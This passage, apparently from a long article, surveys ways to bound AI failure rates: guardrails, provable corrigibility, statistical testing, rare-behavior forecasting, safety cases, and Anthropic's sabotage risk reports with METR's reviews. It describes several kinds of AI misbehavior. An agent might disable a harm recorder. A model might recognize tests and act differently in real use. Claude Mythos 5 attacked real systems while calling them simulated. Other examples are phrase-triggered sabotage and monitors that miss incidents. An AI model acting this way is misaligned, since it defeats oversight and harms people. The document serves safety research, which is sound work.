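The method does deal well with the difference between harm and recorded harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will occur, and another predicts when someone will record harm. As long as the recording works, the data can't distinguish between them. An agent that trusted only the second theory might disable the recorder and count that as safe. A guardrail that keeps both theories can block the first attempt to tamper with the recorder, provided the theory that predicts actual harm treats tampering as harmful.

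Bengio and colleagues leave several large problems open. Nobody knows how to limit the overcaution, calculate the weights efficiently, or quickly find the most pessimistic plausible theory. A full theory of the world would be too big to use, so the method would have to work with partial ones. In practice a neural network would estimate the bound, and the agent might learn to find actions for which the estimate is too low.

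Some overcaution is unavoidable for many rules, as it was for Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide which of a language model's outputs are forbidden, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

Overcaution is likely to get worse as agents become more capable. People would want a highly capable agent mostly for things that nobody has tried, where the predictions of plausible theories can differ most because past data do the least to rule any of them out. The bound would still hold if its assumptions did, but the guardrail might block the actions people built the agent to take.

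### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

When a guardrail relies on a powerful AI's predictions, a further worry is that the predictor itself might be scheming. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has concentrated on this problem. According to LawZero, Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million in joint funding. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that the new research has made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin".

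*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contains the group's main mathematical result. The paper's "Scientist AI" estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the AI learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Developers never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

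Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the chance of the harm by more than a chosen amount. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The predictors that random starting settings could produce can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. Training moves predictors toward better-scoring groups and may also change the mix within a group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share in every group is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all groups. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

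However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and the safety claim depends almost entirely on their reasons for thinking both numbers are small. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm, and R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors.

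Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. But errors in a neural network are often related. A predictor that had failed to learn that a certain style of flattery is harmful could make all 10,000 errors for that reason. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, the example gives little idea of how small R is. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors in groups with similar training scores. This could show that R is large, but couldn't by itself show that it is small.

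Another LawZero study found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had added noise to their internal activity or masked part of it. Some training methods make similar changes, so a model might be able to tell training from real use. A predictor that did well in training but answered differently afterwards must be counted in R.

The theorem also covers less than a bounded safety claim needs. It limits the chance of producing a dangerous predictor, as judged by an ideal reasoner with the same training data. If the data don't reveal a hazard, that reasoner will miss it too. Many releases that each seem safe could add up to serious harm, so developers would need a separate argument about the whole period of use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The case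 doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

LawZero's approach has an advantage over quantilizers as systems become more capable. Making a quantilizer more capable loosens its bound, whereas LawZero argues that a more accurate predictor is safer because it also estimates harm better. But RobotCorp wants an agent that writes code. A predictor could check the agent's work, but a highly capable agent might search for code that the predictor wrongly considers safe, and the theorem doesn't cover such attacks.

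### Certifying obedience for a limited time

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, bounds a different kind of failure. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent gets five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
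3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible side effects;
5. doing its task.

Nayebi gives success at the task so little weight that it can't make up for disobedience, a lie or an irreversible side effect. Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait and tell the truth in a single round where the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off.

An agent can follow every rule and still do harm. Nayebi shows this with an obedient agent whose overseer approves all its actions, including harmful ones. A safety claim about RobotCorp's agent would therefore also depend on staff noticing and refusing dangerous changes.

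Nayebi also proves a bound for several rounds when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, but the conditions are severe. Unless designers cap the rewards, the agent must value each step less than a third as much as the one before, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than 1/59,000 of an immediate one. Such an agent probably could not plan a long project. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of steps. Even with a discount of one-third, it is about 1.7 billion times the learning error after 20 steps.

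In an open-ended setting, attackers might overwrite the five scores. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses the halting problem in the same way as HaltHarm. But he also describes a "decidable island", where the checker looks only a limited number of steps ahead. He states that a randomized test can certify safety within that limit in a reasonable time, and that a developer can prove the result to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or users' data.

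Nayebi defines an agent as "safe" here if it has exactly zero chance of breaking a rule within the limit. Probably no fast test can establish this for agents that make random choices. For example, an agent might pick random values for 50 true-or-false variables and disable its off switch only if they make a certain logical formula false. Certifying this agent as safe would require solving Yao's coNP-complete problem. If just one of the 2^50 combinations made the formula false, the agent would misbehave about once in 10^15 runs, and no practical number of trials would reveal it. A fast test can more plausibly show that violations are rare, which is all a bounded safety claim requires.

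The test also needs a description of the agent's environment, so it again requires a world model. In a short conversation, the environment might be little more than the text a user types, but RobotCorp's includes the factory. Nayebi notes that existing ways to measure honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and that agents working for hours with software tools will need richer data. RobotCorp's claim covers three months, which is much longer than the hours Nayebi discusses.

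## How low a failure rate testing can show

Watching a program can catch a violation but, as Pérez-Acle proved, it can't confirm for every safe program that a violation will never happen. Statistical testing aims only to put an upper limit on how often a system fails. It doesn't require a proof or a theory of how the system works, so evaluators can use it on the largest language models. The number of trials they need grows in proportion to the rarity of failure they want to show.

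### A run without failures

Suppose evaluators run n independent trials, each with the same unknown chance p of failure, and see no failures. A system with failure rate p gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through all n with probability

(1 − p)^n

If p were high, a clean run would be very unlikely. Evaluators therefore choose a small number α and rule out every p that would make a clean run less likely than α. The highest rate they can't rule out solves (1 − p)^n = α, which gives the upper confidence bound:

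p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

At α = 5%, or 95% confidence, the bound is very close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Bound on the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
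| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many. A single failure in n trials raises the 95% bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

A bound of one failure in a million uses would still allow about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. Language models receive billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, so those failures could all happen within a day.

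Tests on this scale are practical for short tasks with clear answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on school mathematics problems generated from templates, with an evaluation size of one million. When a model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.3 in a million, as the formula gives for α = 0.5%. On one template, two models with nearly the same scores on ordinary benchmarks had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

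RobotCorp's claim is much harder to test. It allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm per quarter, so one trial is a whole quarter of work, and the company would need about 30,000 quarters without harm. That is 7,500 years for one agent, or one quarter for 30,000 agents in 30,000 separate factories. Even then the company wouldn't know the result, because code written this quarter could injure someone in five years, and that would also count as a failure. If the true rate were too high, people would be seriously harmed before the company found out. The company would therefore have to run most of the trials in simulation.

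### Failures that nobody notices

The formula assumes that evaluators notice every failure. Suppose their detector, which may be a person or another AI, catches only a share d of them. The chance of a recorded failure in each trial is then dp. A run with no recorded failures shows that dp is at most about 3/n, so

p ≤ 3/(dn)

If d is 10%, three million clean trials support a bound of only 1 in 100,000. If d might be zero, they support no bound, because a system that failed every time would produce the same clean record.

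Evaluators can estimate d by planting known failures. If the detector catches all 30 planted failures, the same reasoning shows with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of failures like those. But real failures may differ from the planted ones, especially if a scheming system is trying to hide them.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how hard it is to know what a detector misses. In July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents the scan found. The scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth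 incident.

Anthropic only then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The result is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show that the search was sensitive. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. By the formula above, finding four out of four supports a d of at least 47% with 95% confidence, assuming the four are a fair sample of the incidents the search might have missed.

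The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on what evaluators count as a trial. The first three incidents involved six separate runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first scan. All four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which Claude had no chance to attack anyone.

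A detector can work well on most failures and miss the worst one, which an average value of d would conceal. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. Of the first three incidents, they caught two but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet the model was attacking as simulated.

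### Why nobody can test aircraft software for long enough

Software engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Aviation usually requires its most critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in a given system over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement isn't excessive.

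In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure was no higher than one in a billion would take about three times as long, without a single failure.

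Butler and Finelli's extrapolation suggests that finding and fixing faults one by one would take far too long to reach the aviation target. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

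Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity, and so can an update to RobotCorp's agent. Unless the company can show that an update leaves the old behavior intact, trials run before the update are evidence only about the earlier version.

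Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, they calculate that the chance of getting through another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. This observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it a 50% chance of running for another billion.

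An observer with good reasons for optimism can conclude more, but most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In one example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must already believe in roughly that figure before the test begins. A good record on past projects doesn't help much. If a method has worked on all ten previous projects, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it works on the next is 11/12.

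How low a failure rate testing can show depends on the system and the budget. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

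Systems that act rarely are the easiest to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to about 16 months. They warn that slow systems usually take longer than a tenth of a second to test on each input, and that someone has to decide whether each answer is right.

Computers have since become so much cheaper that Littlewood and Strigini consider very long simulated tests feasible. They think the doubt is now whether the simulation and the method of identifying failures can be trusted. The same seems true of chatbots, since a company can generate three million replies far more easily than it can make sure it has graded them correctly.

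### What aviation and nuclear power add to tests

Aviation regulators have relied heavily on rules about how engineers write, review and test software, with stricter rules for more dangerous functions. Littlewood and Strigini considered compliance with such rules weak evidence for a specific failure rate. In their paraphrase of DO-178B, the aviation software standard at the time, regulators required a very low failure rate, accepted that nobody could prove software met it, and adopted "some other, insufficient method" of certification. They complained that after 20 years there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices helped. For instance, nobody collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

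Engineers can also make a system easier to assess by changing a trusted design in small steps and keeping it as simple as the job allows. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof and reliability analysis are practical only if engineers design the system for them, with few interacting parts and simple ways of failing.

Another common precaution is to have separate teams write two versions of a program. If each version failed once in 100,000 uses and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10 billion. But some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence of some gain in reliability over a single version. Experiments show that the gain is much smaller than independence would imply.

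Nuclear plants have protection systems whose only function is to shut the reactor down when something else goes wrong. Britain's Sizewell B needed one that would fail at most once in 10 million demands, and the target for a later design was once in a billion. Because such a system has only one function, its program can in principle be a few lines long.

That simplicity allows a better argument. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a suitable design reduces the assessment to simple arithmetic. Suppose a complicated channel, A, and a very simple one, B, can each shut down the reactor. The system fails only if both do, and B can't fail if it contains no faults. So

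P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B contains a fault)

If tests show that channel A fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and experts put the chance that channel B has any fault at 1 in 1,000, multiplying the two figures gives one in a million. Multiplying is more defensible here than for two ordinary programs, because a faultless channel works on hard inputs as well as easy ones. The assessors' doubts about A and B could still be connected, for instance if both channels rely on the same mistaken specification.

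RobotCorp's hard physical limits could serve as B. If no software can make the robot arm move fast enough to injure anyone, the company can rely on much weaker evidence about the agent's code. This works only for harms that a simple device can block. It is hard to imagine a few lines of code that would recognize and stop every harmful thing a general-purpose agent might do.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

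A low failure rate in tests implies a low rate in use only if the tests contain the same situations in about the same proportions. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define the remaining risk as an average over situations. In symbols,

failure rate = Σ P(x)f(x)

where P(x) is how often situation x occurs and f(x) is the chance of failure in it. Testers control how often each situation occurs in their tests, but customers and events determine P(x) in use. The same product can therefore have a different failure rate for each customer, which is the main point of *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026).

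Suppose the tests never include situations that make up a share u of real use. Even a perfect score leaves open the possibility that the system always fails in those situations, so the bound on the overall rate is roughly

3/n + u

If u is 1 in 1,000, three million clean trials support a bound of about 1 in 1,000, not 1 in a million, and more trials of the same kind won't lower it.

Anthropic's incidents came from a gap of this kind. Its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope, and they did not reveal misbehavior this severe. When the company later built such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a system behaves in use is still an open research problem.

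One way to get closer is to replay real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes an old model's reply, has the new model write another, and uses an AI grader to look for misbehavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares this method's predictions with what happened after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts.

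Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, but in the worst case for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, their predictions were on average no better than assuming the rates would stay the same. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

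This approach works for fairly common misbehavior. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also relies on old conversations, but people may ask a more capable model to do new things.

### Different systems that pass the same tests

A system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a simple theorem about two systems that act identically in every situation a test can produce, including any clues that it is a test, but differently elsewhere. Any given test result is equally likely from either system, so no analysis of the results can show which one the evaluators have.

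The theorem assumes that such a pair exists and that evaluators see only behavior. A test still provides evidence about behavior under the conditions it covers, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't call the theorem a universal impossibility result or conclude that testing is useless. To learn more, evaluators would need evidence from inside the system or a reason to exclude the second system in the pair.

He illustrates the theorem with an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. A bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Both could pass every test, which would give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, although the second agent would take the shortcut about half the time in real use. A third agent can't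 find its way without guardrails. It isn't deceptive, but the tests can't distinguish it from the other two either.

Santos-Grueiro also limits how far behavior can change. Let I be the amount of information that a system's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, and let V be the largest possible difference between the chances of any outcome in tests and in use. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If nothing in the surroundings distinguishes tests from real use, V is zero and the test results apply to real use. Otherwise the failure rate in use could exceed the rate in tests by as much as V. To guarantee that the excess is at most one in a million, evaluators would have to make tests so realistic that the best possible guesser, shown equal numbers of tests and real cases, would identify them correctly at most 50.00005% of the time.

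OpenAI's replayed conversations are realistic enough to remove most of the obvious clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as a test, compared with almost 100% for traditional tests. But if the difference of 0.3 percentage points is more than noise, it is 3,000 times too large to support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate for a system that might exploit it. The difference wouldn't matter for a system with no tendency to treat tests differently.

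There is good evidence that current models often recognize tests and that this can change what they do. OpenAI reports that models sometimes reason about what an evaluator would like to see and whether they will be caught. Believing it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation while it attacked real systems. In a simulated version, newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, each time after stating that it was a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world, since these models were right that they were in a simulation.

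### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Evaluators can sometimes estimate the chance of a failure they haven't yet seen. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a prompt 999 times and answer it on the next attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the chance that each prompt would produce a given behavior, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. For a specific answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

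The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred prompts.
2. Take the ten highest and fit a curve to how the maximum grows with the number of prompts.
3. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in use.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from four to two. On the kind of curve Jones and colleagues use, it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the riskiest of 10,000 would have a 1 in 10 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 3.

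They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 prompts of the highest risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and forecast the highest chance of a bad answer to within about 5 percentage points on average.

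These forecasts are useful warnings, but they aren't upper confidence bounds. A forecast that is too low a third of the time can't support a claim at 95% confidence, and the method doesn't measure the uncertainty in its forecasts. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and only to prompts of the kind they had tested.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a low failure rate. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered version, and weight each one to correct for the change. If the altered version gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 1 time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas the zero-failure rule requires 30,000 trials without a failure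 to show that a rate is that low.

They also found that testing each request only once can be very misleading. One version of Meta's Llama gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and it can badly underestimate a kind of failure that the altered version rarely produces.

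In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only the model's answers. It approaches a rare failure in stages, which might mean keeping the 10% of prompts that produce the worst answers, generating similar prompts, keeping the worst 10% of those, and so on. Five stages reach behavior with a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But their prompts come from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of words. They say the results allow fair comparisons between models but don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

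Most of these methods need some trace of a failure in the cases that evaluators sample. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an engineer can overload a bridge to learn how it will behave under normal traffic, but software can fail on one particular combination of inputs and work perfectly on those next to it. Suppose RobotCorp's agent would sabotage code only after seeing a certain phrase. Every prompt without the phrase could have an elicitation probability of almost zero, and a curve fitted to the ten highest probabilities would not show how the agent behaves when the phrase appears.

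## Safety cases and published risk reports

Tests alone can't establish RobotCorp's claim, and engineers can prove only parts of it. But the company can combine its proofs, test results and expert judgements in a safety case, a written argument that other people can check for mistakes. Anthropic has published something close to a safety case about its own models since 2025, and OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in the fall of 2026.

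### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, establishes facts that people can trust. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A large claim usually depends on several smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

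RobotCorp wants to show that the agent's honest mistakes have at most a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm this quarter. It might divide this into three smaller claims (the figures are invented):

1. The agent has at most a 10% chance of writing a dangerous change to the code.
2. The company's checks have at most a 2% chance of missing it.
3. The robot's physical limits have at most a 1% chance of failing to prevent the injury.

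The evidence would come from tests of the agent, trials with planted bugs and an inspection of the hardware. The argument is that the harm requires all three failures, so the company can multiply the figures:

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

This is correct only if each figure accounts for the earlier failures. The changes that get past the checks might be unusual, such as code that makes the robot drop a heavy part when the physical limits only control its speed. If the limits prevent only half of those injuries, the risk is 1 in 1,000, and the conclusion is wrong by a factor of 50 even if all the test results are accurate.

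Lee and colleagues sort arguments into five kinds, which can overlap. RobotCorp could use all of them:

- *Demonstrative*: a proof shows that the agent can't write to the environment that checks its code.
- *Comparative*: the agent's code injures people no more often than code by the company's own programmers.
- *Causal or explanatory*: the motor is too weak to move the arm at a dangerous speed.
- *Risk-based*: the estimated chance of harm is below the limit that the company has set.
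- *Normative*: the robot complies with the relevant safety standard.

Comparative arguments are common for AI because there is often no agreed right answer to test against. Lee and colleagues point out that the people or systems used as the baseline may never have gone through formal certification.

Safety cases suit aircraft and reactors better than AI models. Aircraft engineers start from a specification and have established methods for listing what could go wrong, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. The model's owner may also change it without telling the customers who rely on it. RobotCorp doesn't let the agent merge code after an update until the company has retested the agent, but this rule is useful only if RobotCorp knows about the update.

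### Arguments from inability

In the 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues listed four reasons a developer might give for believing that an AI won't cause a catastrophe. The AI may be unable to cause one, outside measures may be strong enough to prevent one, the AI may be trustworthy despite being capable of causing one, or credible AI advisers may judge it to be safe. They reserved the last reason for much more powerful systems.

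An inability argument concludes that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. It takes five steps:

1. List every route by which the system could cause the harm.
2. For each route, find a task that the system would have to complete.
3. Test the system on that task or an easier version of it.
4. Show that it failed for lack of ability, and not because the testers gave it poor tools or because it was holding back.
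5. Show that it will remain unable to do the task for as long as the claim lasts.

If the harm can't happen by some route unless the system completes a certain task, then the chance of harm by that route is no higher than the chance that it completes the task. Adding up the routes gives

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(system completes the hardest required task on the route)

Suppose a scheming agent could harm RobotCorp's customers by only two routes, and each requires a task that the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing during the quarter. The total probability of harm is then at most 1 in 50,000, which is within the company's budget of 1 in 40,000 for scheming. A third route with the same odds would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 33,000 and exceed the budget, so the argument depends on a complete list of routes.

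Showing directly that the agent succeeds at most once in 100,000 tries would take about 300,000 failures in a row. In practice, inability arguments usually rely on a margin: if the system can't do a much easier task, it almost certainly can't do the real one.

The main advantage of the method is that it doesn't require knowing what the system wants, so the argument works as well for a scheming system as for an obedient one. DeepMind used this type of argument to claim that its model could not do severe harm by scheming. The objection that "basic situational awareness" was too vague applies to the third step, because testers need to know exactly which ability the system must lack.

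### Anthropic's ratings

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of a document that its safety policy would require for more capable models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rated the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". They called the document a risk report because they were estimating the level of risk. "Safety case" might have implied that the risk met a standard chosen in advance, as RobotCorp's claim requires.

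The report made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's main model. The first was that the model was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second was that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on complex tasks. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two are inability claims. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the general claims sufficient, so they also assessed nine routes to catastrophe, such as the model interfering with safety research or with decisions in a major government.

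Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, again with a rating of "very low". It based this rating on experience with earlier models, a pre-release assessment of the new model's behavior, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. In August the company changed its rating to "low".

| | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
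| Rating | Very low, but not negligible | Very low, but not negligible | Low |
| Harm | Misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe | Misaligned actions that substantially enable a catastrophe | Misaligned tampering with an organization's systems or decisions that raises the risk of serious harm later |
| Scope | Mainly Claude Opus 4, used inside or outside the company | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" |
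| Date of assessment | Summer 2025, with evidence mostly up to August 20 | February 2026 | July 15, 2026 |
| Deadline for the harm | None | None | None |
| Probability | In words only | In words only | In words only |

The dates are when Anthropic assessed the risk, not when the harm would have to occur. If an AI planted a flaw in July 2026 that led to a catastrophe in 2035, the August rating would cover it. The three ratings concern different models and slightly different lists of routes, so the change from "very low" to "low" doesn't measure one quantity over time.

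Small changes in wording can considerably alter a claim's scope. Anthropic revised parts of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publishing it. The new wording made clear that certain passages covered only alignment failures similar to those already found in that model, not every future alignment risk.

### How the August report models the risk

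The August report treats risk as expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Anthropic first separates two sources of harm that it considers small: someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model, and routes to catastrophe missing from its list. For the routes on the list, it considers three types of misalignment. In simplified form, each contributes

P(misalignment exists) × harm if nothing intervenes × P(safeguards fail)

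| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nothing intervenes | Do safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, the company has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Rated together with the harm: low | Rated together with existence: low | Likely |

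This makes it much easier to see where someone might disagree, but verbal probabilities can't be multiplied to give an overall risk. For misalignment that is present in most situations, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance that it exists and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the safeguards work, which gives a 0.4% chance that it exists and the safeguards fail. Another might choose 0.01% and 80%, which gives 0.002%. Both readings are reasonable, but the results differ by a factor of 200.

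Anthropic gives four arguments for its conclusion that misalignment of this type is "very unlikely". Two of them conclude that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose the odds start out even and each argument makes misalignment five times less likely in odds terms. Four independent arguments would give odds of 625 to 1 against, or a chance of about 0.16%. But if all four rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and the odds stay even when it is false, the chance is about 5%.

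Anthropic's report relies on an assumption, although some of its four arguments depend on it more than others. The assumption, stated as Claim 1, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without Anthropic noticing. If this is true, the fact that staff haven't seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any, but if it is false, much of the case fails at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude's own trustworthiness is what is being assessed.

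Anthropic attributes the rating change to the incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during security tests. In a later document about two newer models, it says the "low" rating reflects "increased uncertainty" after the incidents were disclosed. The August report adds that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic came to think a catastrophe was more likely or became less sure of its estimate. The two are connected, because extra doubt about a very small probability usually raises it, as Ord and colleagues showed, but readers can't tell from a single word how much each has changed.

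### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed this series of reports from the beginning. It agreed with the rating every time, but its doubts about the arguments grew.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed nine minor and three significant problems, none serious enough to change the report's conclusion. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of misaligned reasoning without the tests making this obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

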